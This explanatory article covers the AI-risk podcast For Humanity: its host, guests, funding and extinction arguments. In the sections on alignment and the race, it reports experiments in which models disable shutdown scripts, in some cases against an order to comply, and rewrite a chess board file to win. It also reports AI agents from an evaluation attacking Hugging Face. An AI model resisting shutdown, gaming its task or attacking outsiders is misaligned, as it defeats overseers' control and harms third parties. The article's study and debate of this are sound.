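# For Humanity: An AI Risk Podcast, its episodes, guests and recurring arguments

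## What is For Humanity, and who has appeared on it?

*For Humanity: An AI Risk Podcast* is an American interview show devoted to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human being. John Sherman, a former television reporter based in Baltimore, has hosted it since October 2023 for listeners with no technical background. The show had reached episode 84 by May 2026, and its guests had included a co-author of the best-known AI textbook, a member of Congress, a seventh grader and a woman who calls a chatbot her husband.

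On The AI Risk Network's Apple Podcasts page for *For Humanity*, the producers promise "regular people" a show "solely about the threat of human extinction from AGI". They also assert that the makers of AI openly admit their work could kill everyone in as little as two to ten years. The first trailer, in October 2023, came with the same timeframe, which was still in the description in June 2026. In the feed's episode notes, Sherman shortened it to two years for most of the first twelve months. "This podcast is not journalism. But it's not opinion either," he wrote in the notes, and by the summer of 2024 he had added that it was a long public service announcement.

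The show relies on a few terms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it gives the outputs it does. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Sherman's was 75% in September 2024 and 75 to 80% in April 2026, according to the show's notes.

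Sherman came to AI risk from outside the field. Brockel Press' *John Sherman Literally Everyone on Earth Will Die That's What He Wrote* (2023), a profile by a friend, describes his career in television news and lists his awards: a Peabody at age 29, a duPont-Columbia, a national Emmy and sixteen regional Emmys. He then opened Storyfarm, a media company he was still running when the podcast began. He started the show after reading about existential risk from AI and becoming alarmed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. The Center (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit where he worked briefly in 2025, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023.

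### From clip show to flagship

The first trailer, 92 seconds long, came out on 25 October 2023, and episode 1, "Please Look Up", followed five days later. In that episode, Sherman introduced alignment and interpretability as the two biggest unsolved problems in AI safety, and in November he gave each its own episode. These were narrated explainers with recordings of experts cut in. In the interpretability episode, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, all well known for warning about extinction, describe AI systems as black boxes.

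Episode 6, on 6 December, applied the same method to a single recording, a public debate about AI risk held in Toronto the previous June. In the debate, Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that AI threatens human existence, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Sherman renamed the sides "Team Save Us" and "Team Kill Us", and said in the notes that the labels were his. The rest of the first seven episodes were already conversations: a two-part interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in late November and a discussion with mothers on 14 December. All seven ran between 28 and 53 minutes.

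Sherman released the next 34 episodes almost exactly weekly, reaching number 41 on 14 August 2024. By then the show consisted mainly of long interviews and followed a set format. A trailer of three to nine minutes usually appeared on Monday and the full episode on Wednesday. Full episodes most often lasted between 65 and 105 minutes, though Leahy's interview that November ran to almost two and a half hours. The guest did not always appear at the start, and in April 2025 the interview with the seventh grader began after 33 minutes. Some episodes closed with a segment that Sherman called a "celebration of life". In October 2024 he had to drop one of these segments because YouTube had flagged the song for copyright.

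In the notes from this period, Sherman repeatedly urged listeners to join PauseAI, an international volunteer movement. It campaigns for a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) until someone can show that it is safe. From the end of September 2024, he also invited listeners to a Thursday evening Zoom call on Storyfarm's account. In December 2024 he travelled to Washington with Louis Berman and Felix De Simone of PauseAI to lobby congressional staff, and he based episode 56 on the trip. The trailers had stopped by then.

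The title changed from "An AI Safety Podcast" to "An AI Risk Podcast" between episodes 7 and 41, but Sherman kept the old name in the standard text of his notes until October 2024, and his *For Humanity* feed still used it in December.

A larger reorganisation came in mid-2025. *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, The AI Risk Network's notice seeking a volunteer to present a new programme, stated that the *For Humanity* YouTube channel would become The AI Risk Network on 16 July 2025, with Sherman as president. On 24 July, in the notes to episode 67, Sherman introduced "five shows, one mission", with *For Humanity* as the long-form interview programme.

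The older show slowed to an episode every second weekend from late September 2025 to the end of March 2026, with one gap at New Year, and lengths have since ranged from 39 minutes to an hour and 41 minutes. Sherman also travelled more. In March 2026 he reported from Brussels on PauseCon, a gathering of PauseAI volunteers, and he has spent time in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, a town of about 2,000 people beside an enormous data center. In April 2026 The AI Risk Network replaced its episode notes, which had been a paragraph and some bullet points, with essays on the newsletter service Substack. At least one essay had a longer version for paying subscribers.

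Feed totals are an unreliable count of episodes. A directory page for The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* feed showed 123 items in May 2026, when the numbered episodes had reached 84. Trailers account for most of the difference. The directories also disagree with one another. One listed 121 items in December 2025, when episode 75 was the newest, and the next nine episodes should have brought the total to 130 by May.

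The radio.de entry for The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* had 141 items by 25 September 2026. If the December count was right, about nine of those appeared after mid-June, slightly more than a fortnightly schedule would yield. In the newest, Yampolskiy made his third appearance and discussed an incident from that summer in which, according to an independent investigation, about 700 AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

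### The guests

The main written record of these conversations is the notes that the show's team publishes to promote them. The notes are reliable enough about who appeared and when, but because they are promotional, they are a weaker guide to what a guest established.

Researchers have appeared on the podcast since its first month. Yampolskiy, who directs a cyber security laboratory at the University of Louisville, returned in September 2024 to compare his p(doom) of 99.999% with the 50% given by Liron Shapira, a technology executive who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. Later that month, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on technical AI risk, discussed whether developers could control AI models before anyone has solved alignment. Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and had previously appeared in an archive clip, was a guest in November 2024. Stuart Russell,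 the textbook author, appeared in October 2025. David Krueger, an AI professor who had a part in the 2023 CAIS statement, followed in February 2026, and The AI Risk Network published its interview with Jeffrey Ladish in June. Ladish used to work at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, where his team has tested whether AI models will let people switch them off.

Campaigners are the next group of guests, and several came from PauseAI or related organisations. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, talked in October 2024 about why the movement had stayed small. Maxime Fournes appeared in January 2026 as the new head of PauseAI Global. Max Winga appeared in January 2025 as a safety research engineer, and again in Brussels in March 2026 as a member of the campaign group Control AI, when he debated strategy with Sherman. In September 2025 Sherman interviewed two men on hunger strike outside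 the London headquarters of the AI company DeepMind. Another guest, Peter Sparber, who once helped design the tobacco industry's fight against regulation, explained in January 2026 how he thinks AI companies are copying it.

The AI Risk Network lists the journalists Kevin Roose and Jacob Ward as guests. Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, was writing a book on AGI when he appeared in May 2025. Ward, who appeared in December 2025, worries less about extinction than about people losing the habit of choosing for themselves. In April 2026, the documentary director Daniel Roher discussed his film on AI, for which he had interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Legislators have also appeared. In October 2025, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, discussed his bill to regulate frontier AI. Bill Foster, a physicist and member of the US House of Representatives, appeared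 that December.

Other guests have no professional stake in AI, or none that they chose. The mothers in episode 7 were the first. In April 2025 Sherman interviewed the parents of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who died in November 2024. They dispute the official finding of suicide. Later that month Dylan Pothier, the seventh grader, appeared with his mother and his teacher. In February 2026 Dorothy Bartomeo, a mechanic and mother of five, described her attachment to a ChatGPT model and her grief when OpenAI withdrew it. Elena Schlossberg, a former school counselor who has fought data centers in Northern Virginia for twelve years, appeared in May 2026. She had not heard the case for extinction risk laid out until Sherman did so during the recording.

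Few guests have wanted advanced AI to be built. In September 2024 Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, argued for thinking about how AGI could become humanity's "worthy successor". In February 2025 Jad Tarifi, a former leader of Google's first generative AI team, described his company's plan for a world with trillions of AGI-enabled robots by 2035. Between March 2025 and June 2026 no guest came from a company trying to build AGI. The closest was Jon Billow, whose firm installs electrical equipment in data centers. He told Sherman in May 2026 that communities can site and build data centers responsibly.

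Over time the podcast has shifted towards guests who organise, lobby or persuade. The AI Risk Network's notes list varied guests in the second half of 2024, including an actor, a child psychologist, the head of the forecasting site Metaculus and a researcher who studies where money for AI safety goes. Of the ten episodes from January to mid-June 2026, five were mainly about how to campaign rather than whether AI might kill everyone (those with Sparber, Fournes, Winga, Schlossberg and the communications strategist Philip Trippenbach). Only Krueger and Ladish came as AI researchers, and Krueger was there partly to present a new advocacy nonprofit.

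### Money and ownership

The podcast's first funding came from listeners. Through the autumn of 2024, Sherman's notes included a PayPal link. In November he began offering monthly subscriptions of $10, $25 or $100, and in December he added a $1 tier. In June 2025 he told supporters that every cent went to getting more viewers for the channel. The podcast also gained sponsors that year, including Ground News, a service for comparing news coverage, which sponsored it in August and September.

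In March 2025, Sherman interviewed Anthony Aguirre on the podcast. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that received more than $650 million in cryptocurrency from one donor in 2021. Sherman asked him why the institute was not spending the money, then requested $10 million for media projects that Sherman would direct.

He did raise some money, but far less, and from few donors. The network's legal entity is GuardRailNow, a tax-exempt charity that Sherman founded and leads as executive director. The AI Risk Network lists GuardRailNow's web address as its own on a nonprofit directory, so the two are in practice one organisation. The AI Risk Network's *Amplifying AI Extinction Risk Awareness Before It's Too Late*, an appeal on the grants site Manifund, puts the money received at about $199,000. CAIS gave $160,000 of that, Louis Berman $25,000, and private donors less than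 $14,000. A staff member told a commenter there that the network's costs were about $50,000 a month, so the total would have lasted roughly four months.

CAIS, Sherman's former employer, thus supplied four-fifths of the money. Berman also has ties to the podcast. He lobbied in Washington with Sherman and sits on the board, and the notes advertise his book. At least one appeal to strangers has done worse. In *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, Sherman asked for $300,000 on a donations site, where the counter showed $250 from a single donor.

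The money pays for more than *For Humanity*. The Manifund appeal names six staff, including a video editor and a YouTube specialist, and four sister shows. The AI Risk Network's *Warning Shots* is a weekly discussion of AI news with Sherman, Shapira and Michael Zafiris. *Unsafe Mode* is a show for parents, hosted by parents who volunteer. Sherman also presents *Last Laugh*, in which comedians take on AI risk. *Am I?* is about whether AI systems might be conscious. It shares its title with a documentary about the work of Cameron Berg, a researcher whom Sherman interviewed on *For Humanity* in June 2025.

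## How does the show argue that AI could kill everyone?

The case for extinction on *For Humanity* has changed little since 2023. Sherman and his guests rarely set it out in order, but the episode notes contain five claims that together make it up:

1. The people who build AI say that it could cause human extinction (the standard show description, from October 2023).
2. They can neither align it reliably nor see how it works inside (episodes 2 and 3, November 2023).
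3. A system far more intelligent and curious than people would not accept their control (the interviews with Daniel Roher and Elena Schlossberg, spring 2026).
4. All this could happen within years (the show description again, and Sherman's own estimate in the Roher interview).
5. The public never agreed to take the risk (episode 7, December 2023).

The claim about consent is moral, while the others are factual and depend on one another. For example, a machine's resistance to control would matter only if someone had built a highly intelligent machine and failed to align it.

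### What AI's makers have said

In 2024 Sherman regularly linked in The AI Risk Network's notes to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

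The sentence gives no probability or date. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign it, since even a small chance of losing everyone might deserve priority. It supports Sherman's claim that AI's makers think their work could kill all humans, but not his timeline of "in as soon as 2 years".

Some insiders have since given estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just announced he was leaving Anthropic and had accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030 (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). That is close to Sherman's timeframe, but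 it is one researcher's view.

This kind of testimony establishes what experts fear, but not how it would happen. The computer scientist Andrew Ng raised that problem in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter he wrote a week after the CAIS statement. He said he respected several of the signatories but could not see how AI could lead to extinction. He also passed on a suspicion that talk of doom is meant to distract regulators from privacy and antitrust rules that would cost technology companies money. That suspicion fits badly with a researcher resigning, or with Hubinger's public admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Ng's first objection is harder to dismiss, and Sherman has to answer it with his remaining factual claims.

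### Alignment and the shutdown tests

In the notes to episode 2, Sherman wrote that AI's makers "have no idea how to control their technology". A week later he wrote of current systems that "no one has any clue how they work inside". At the time he supported these claims with clips of worried experts. Jeffrey Ladish offered experiments as evidence when he appeared on the show in June 2026.

In The AI Risk Network's account of the interview, Ladish's team at Palisade Research gave AI models maths problems to solve on a virtual computer. Partway through, the machine displayed a notice that it was about to shut down. Models looked for the shutdown code and disabled it so that they could finish. Ladish was not very surprised by this, but he was surprised that a model would still rewrite the code "a meaningful share of the time" after the researchers added a plain instruction to allow the shutdown.

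*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen leading models. Each model worked through a series of problems, running a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, the researchers told the model that running the command again would trigger a script that switched it off. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

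When the researchers then told the models to comply, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. The figure was 67% when they told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and 2% when they said that the instruction took priority over "literally any other". These results support Ladish's claim of a meaningful share for Grok 4, but hardly at all for o3 or GPT-5.

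Thorstad doubts that the study tells us much about extinction. The models were instructed to complete a task, and nothing indicated that shutdown would be more than an interruption. Schlatter's team used only one task, in which resisting shutdown harmed nobody, and one model accounted for most of the resistance. Thorstad also cites a follow-up by DeepMind researchers. When they explained to three leading models that they could shut down by continuing to fetch problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted being replaced, so confusion about the instructions seems to better explain much of the original result.

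The tests show that capable models will disable an off switch to finish a job when their instructions leave room for it, and that at least one did so despite a clear order not to. They do not show that any model wants to survive, or that one would resist shutdown if resisting would cause a disaster.

Ladish had seen similar behaviour in an earlier experiment with chess. His team set models to play Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them, and some found the file that stored the position and rewrote it so that they were winning. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way the designers did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in models from every frontier company. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning (trial and error with automatic grading) substantially increased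 it, and the usual countermeasures reduced but did not eliminate it. This supports Ladish's remark to Sherman that such training has made models both more capable and more willing to cheat. But in most of the study's tests at least one model rarely cheated, so cheating is not inevitable in capable AI. None of these experiments harmed outsiders, but the attack on Hugging Face did, about a month after Ladish's interview.

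Sherman's guests have contradicted one another about interpretability. In December 2025 Bill Foster argued that it was collapsing as models evolved, according to The AI Risk Network. Six months later Ladish said that it had made real progress, and that researchers can detect signs that a model is considering whether it is being tested, even if its output never mentions this. He was more worried that AI agents now write hundreds of thousands of lines of code that no engineer has time to read, so companies increasingly rely on AI to check AI.

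"No clue" was therefore an exaggeration, and it is a bigger one now. Some people inside the AI companies support the narrower claim that nobody has a dependable method for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios reported. But even the narrower claim does not quite establish Sherman's conclusion that nobody could control the machine. As he discussed with Buck Shlegeris, developers might keep a model under control without having aligned it, in which case unsolved alignment would be dangerous but not fatal.

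### Would a smarter system accept control?

Sherman adds his own argument, which is based on curiosity. In April 2026, he asked Roher why a system a million times smarter than people would tolerate their control if curiosity is at the core of intelligence. In the Schlossberg interview, he argued that a system designed to learn and explore would not stay inside its guardrails once it was vastly more intelligent than its overseers.

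Roher asked why a system that clever could not equally become a "benevolent guide". This is a good reply because Sherman moves from how intelligent a system is to what it would want, and intelligence alone does not settle that. A curious machine might find people interesting and want to keep them. But Roher's benevolent guide is also only a possibility. He gave no reason to expect benevolence, and said he would rather focus on what people can do now than speculate about superintelligence.

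A better-known argument for the same conclusion, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, doesn't rely on curiosity. Whatever a system's final goal is, it will usually have a better chance of achieving it if it continues to exist. So systems with very different goals, even dull ones, are likely to protect themselves, and might resist operators who try to shut them down.

Thorstad objects that an AI system may have several goals at once. If one of them is respect for what people want, it could outweigh the usefulness of staying switched on. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would also badly set back many goals, which gives a system with those goals a reason to avoid it. To conclude that AI would resist shutdown even when its actions were about to kill everyone, a defender of the argument needs further premises about which goals such systems will have and how strongly they will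 hold them. The dispute therefore returns to alignment, or whether developers can give a system the goals they intend. If they can, the guide Roher describes is possible. Otherwise, Sherman can argue that AI is dangerous without assuming it is curious.

Other opponents doubt that anyone will build such a system. Sherman aired two of them in episode 6, on the Munk Debate. The Toronto debate's resolution was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Melanie Mitchell opposed it, arguing that stories of a malevolent or misguided superintelligence are speculation unsupported by existing AI, as the commentary podcast *Munk Debate on AI* paraphrases her. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who argued on her side, has put the probability of doom below 0.01%, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*.

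Mitchell's objection was stronger in June 2023 than it is now. In experiments since then, models have disabled a shutdown script, and agents have attacked a real company. The objection still applies to the last step of the argument, from misbehaving models to human extinction, because there is no comparable evidence for that step.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the resolution, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reported that only 3% changed their minds, so a clear majority still thought the threat was real. The opinion of this Toronto audience has no bearing on which side was right.

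In episode 41 (August 2024), Sherman and Liron Shapira went line by line through *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't*, a column by David Brooks of the *New York Times*. Brooks (2024) argued that AI would remain a useful tool and never replace people. He wrote that it lacks consciousness, agency, emotions and moral sentiments, and that those who fear it underestimate the human mind. The notes record Sherman's anger at the column but none of his or Shapira's rebuttals.

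A reader of the rationalist forum LessWrong argued in *Critique of ‘Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn’t’ by David Brooks* that Brooks names no testable ability that AI will never have. A system could lack every inner quality on his list and still do everything a person does. The models in Ladish's chess experiment rewrote the board without needing moral sentiments. Brooks also mentions only one danger, misuse by bad people, and does not address the possibility that an AI system might itself act against its makers. He does allow that AI is "more powerful than us in some ways, but narrower", which is consistent with almost any advance, including an OpenAI model's proof of a famous open problem in mathematics in September 2026.

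The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot make superintelligent AI because nobody knows how. He thinks it would take many key innovations and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. If he is right, Sherman's case fails for now. But Newport's point concerns what researchers know today, and they are getting help from AI. Axios reported that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", an AI system that assists in building its successors. With such help, researchers could find the missing innovations sooner than the history of the field would suggest.

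### How soon?

The two years given in the November 2023 notes ended in November 2025 without human extinction. This doesn't refute the warning, since "as soon as" describes what could happen, but a warning in that form can never turn out to be wrong. The show description's longer range of two to ten years has the same weakness. It meant 2025 to 2033 when Sherman first used the phrase, but by June 2026 the same words meant 2028 to 2036.

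Sherman has also repeated shorter forecasts. In January 2025, in the notes to episode 57, he reported that Sam Altman expected AGI that year and asked, "Will we survive the year?" By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI. AI has advanced quickly, as Sherman warned in 2023 that it would, but the catastrophe he linked to that progress has not happened. In February 2026, David Krueger said there were less than five years left to change course, which is a deadline for action rather than a forecast of when people would die.

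Jon Billow told Sherman in May 2026 that large data centers are likely to be delayed, because each needs permits, a grid connection, power equipment, cooling and chips, and has to wait if any one of these is missing. He said roughly five manufacturers take the orders for critical power equipment, and all of them are overloaded. By his figures, the United States has about 50 gigawatts of data center capacity, a quarter of it for AI, with another five gigawatts under construction and seven to twelve in the backlog. When Sherman asked how long a project promised within a year would really take, Billow's bet was "in the order of five to seven years".

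In the notes, The AI Risk Network turned this into a much bolder claim, that any timeline should be multiplied by five to seven. A data center promised in three years would then take 15 to 21. Billow installs this equipment for a living, so he is a good source on backlogs, but he is a weaker one on when AI becomes dangerous, because companies can keep improving their models with the computers they already have. In the same notes, the network advertises a discussion for paying subscribers about whether AI needs any new data centers to reach the "danger zone". Billow wanted people to use the delay to get governance and alignment right.

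### The p(doom) debate

The three figures from episode 44, in September 2024 (Yampolskiy's 99.999%, Shapira's 50% and Sherman's 75%), are easier to compare as chances of survival. Yampolskiy gave humanity 1 chance in 100,000, Shapira 1 in 2 and Sherman 1 in 4. Shapira's estimate is twice Sherman's and 50,000 times Yampolskiy's.

Moving from Shapira's even odds to Yampolskiy's estimate would require evidence about 100,000 times more likely to appear in a world where AI kills everyone than in one where it doesn't. The shutdown tests don't provide evidence nearly that strong. TechRadar has also quoted Yampolskiy at 99.999999%, which puts the chance of survival at 1 in 100 million, a thousand times lower than the figure he gave in the debate. The extra nines seem to be there more for emphasis than as the result of a calculation.

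The debaters' estimates may not measure the same thing. Shapira's 50% refers to extinction "within our lifetimes", according to *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, whose author had raised a personal estimate from 3.38% in about a year. Shapira's estimate was still 50% in 2026, when he published *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. By April of that year, Sherman's estimate was 75 to 80% within two to five years, which is far more alarming than Shapira's because it places so much of the danger so soon.

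If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the chance of surviving five years is (1 − *r*)⁵. A 75% risk over five years leaves a 25% chance of survival, so *r* is about 24%. If the same 75% risk falls within two years, *r* is 50%. For Sherman's upper figure of 80%, the yearly risks are about 28% and 55%. Hubinger's 10% in a decade, which he gave as a minimum, comes to about 1% a year.

Humanity's survival since the podcast began is a weak test of these estimates. If the risk of extinction were 24% a year, humanity would have had a 44% chance of surviving from October 2023 to October 2026, so its survival would not be very surprising. At 50% a year, the chance would have been 12.5%. People who worry about extinction usually expect the risk to grow as AI improves, which makes survival in the early years even less informative.

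All these figures are personal judgments, because nobody has measured the probability of extinction from AI and there is no record of similar cases from which to calculate it. Informed people's estimates vary widely. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*, Shapira says the economist Robin Hanson's estimate is below 1%. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not As Much Of A Doomer* (2023) lists estimates from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, with the median machine learning researcher in one survey at 5 to 10%. The notes to the Alex Bores interview give "up to a 10% chance", which is well below Sherman's own figure and much closer to that survey. Even 10% would be enough for his purpose, since few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

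### Who agreed to this?

In episode 7, a discussion with mothers, Sherman objected that nobody had offered the public a choice about taking this risk. He wrote in The AI Risk Network's notes that "30-something tech dudes" wrongly believe they have authorization to "toy with killing our children". Ladish made the point more soberly in 2026, saying that a few companies are imposing a huge risk on people who mostly never agreed to bear it.

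One reply to Sherman is that societies have never asked for everyone's consent before adopting a technology. In his 2023 letter, Ng endorsed the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that new inventions regularly set off a moral panic, citing early fears of cars and elevators. These examples do little to answer Sherman's argument, because neither cars nor elevators could have killed everyone.

Ng's list of benefits is a bigger problem for Sherman. If AI saves lives through better medicine and safer cars, then slowing it down means some people will die who would have been saved, and they haven't consented either. Sherman devoted an August 2024 episode to complaining that AI companies are vague about the good future they promise. That is a fair complaint about their grander promises, but it doesn't answer the point about medicine.

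The lack of consent matters more the larger the risk is. If LeCun is right and the chance of extinction is below 1 in 10,000, a government might reasonably accept it for the benefits, as governments accept other small risks on their citizens' behalf. If it is above 1 in 10, as Hubinger believes, it is hard to see what benefit would entitle a company to take that chance without people's consent.

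## What does the show say about the AI race and how to stop it?

In his first interview, in November 2023, Sherman talked to Roman Yampolskiy about how people at frontier AI companies can go to work every day on something they know might cause human extinction, according to The AI Risk Network's notes. Later guests have mostly attributed this to a race in which each company fears that a rival will get to AGI first, so its employees and executives carry on even if they are frightened of what they are building.

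### Why worried people keep building

If the leaders of one company think advanced AI is dangerous and stop while their rivals continue, someone else will build the dangerous system, perhaps a few months later, and their company will have lost its customers and investors for nothing. So they continue. Their rivals reason the same way, and everyone races even though all of them might prefer that everyone stopped.

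It is less clear what a company should do if its rivals did stop. Leaders who think extinction unlikely would be tempted to carry on and take the whole market, while those who think it likely would have good reason to stop too, since winning the race would gain them nothing if it killed everyone. But they would need to be sure that the others had stopped, so a lot depends on whether companies and countries can check on one another.

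In June 2026, according to The AI Risk Network, Jeffrey Ladish said that many employees of AI companies care about getting AI right, but that the companies reward speed and capability however worried their staff may be. His example of someone who had reached his limit was Daniel Kokotajlo, who reportedly gave up a large amount of equity so that he could speak freely. Ladish thinks most employees keep going to work and advancing the technology a little at a time.

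In July, some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs took a step short of resigning by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Having that option would not commit any company to slowing down.

In October 2025, Stuart Russell told Sherman that the head of a major AI company saw a "Chernobyl-scale AI disaster" as the best hope for a good future, according to The AI Risk Network. The executive reportedly thought that only a catastrophe would alert the world to the danger in time. Russell did not name the executive, so nobody else can confirm the remark or judge how seriously to take it.

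Russell gave more of the executive's reasoning in a December interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). The executive thought that only a disaster would lead to regulation, and that without regulation a much bigger disaster would follow. Any chief executive who tried to slow down would "just get replaced". Fortune (2026) later reported Russell's belief that the chief executive of every main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove them.

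Later events offer a limited test of the executive's theory. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was nothing like Chernobyl, yet by the end of October two New York legislators had proposed a much tougher AI law, citing recent AI incidents, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The state had already passed its first law on frontier AI in 2025. Legislators will evidently regulate AI without a catastrophe, though it may still take one for them to stop the race.

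### Would a pause help China?

Critics usually object that a pause binds only those who agree to it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls proposals for a pause largely futile, because no major power will hold back its own AI while adversaries advance theirs, openly or in secret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely.

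Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-month pause would use up part of that lead, and a three-year pause would use up all of it unless China paused too.

Eli Lifland, writing for the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the world needs many years to solve alignment. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. If he is right, the United States cannot gain enough time by slowing down alone. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. They therefore disagree about China largely because they disagree about how long alignment will take.

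Lifland still wants an American pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume work, as slowly as they could without losing. This answers part of R Street's objection, since the United States would not have to hold back indefinitely while China carried on. In July 2026 his group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

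A ban would also need enforcement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead anyway. It calls for a treaty with real monitoring, and cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents.

Guests' replies on the podcast are less complete, at least in the notes. Ladish made a case for coordination. David Krueger discussed whether treaties can work, but the notes leave out his answer. Elena Schlossberg, the data center campaigner, rejected the idea that opposing data centers lets China win, and said that Virginia alone has more of them than China. That might be enough to answer a developer who brings up China at a county meeting, but it doesn't answer Amodei, because the number of data centers doesn't show how powerful their chips are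 or how close each country is to superintelligence.

### Asking governments to act

Most of the remedies discussed on the show in 2024 and 2025 called for government action. On their trip to Washington in December 2024, Sherman and the PauseAI campaigners asked for AI regulation in general, and the episode notes don't mention a specific bill.

Anthony Aguirre brought a more detailed programme in March 2025. His essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes four measures:

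1. Governments would track the computing power that goes into large AI systems.
2. They would cap the amount that anyone could use to train or run one.
3. Developers of the most autonomous, general and capable systems would be strictly liable for harm, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
4. Safety standards would become stricter as systems became more dangerous.

The caps are the most directly relevant to the race because they would hold every company to the same limit, if someone could catch those that cheat.

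The two hunger strikers Sherman interviewed outside DeepMind's London headquarters that September appealed to the company instead. The notes call them only Michael and Dennis. They wanted a pause in frontier AI development, and they wanted leaders such as Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to commit publicly to slowing the race. If Russell is right about the pressure on chief executives, Hassabis could hardly have agreed unless his rivals did the same.

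Alex Bores came on the show in October 2025 to discuss his RAISE Act, the only one of these proposals that has become law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send summaries of the risks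 from models they use internally to the state.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million from large developers for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

None of this stops a company from building superintelligence, as long as it publishes a plan and follows it. The Act might not even have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack seems to fit none of them. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, but excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior. Lawyers could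 argue over whether the attack qualifies. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. OpenAI did report the attack to the European Union's AI Office.

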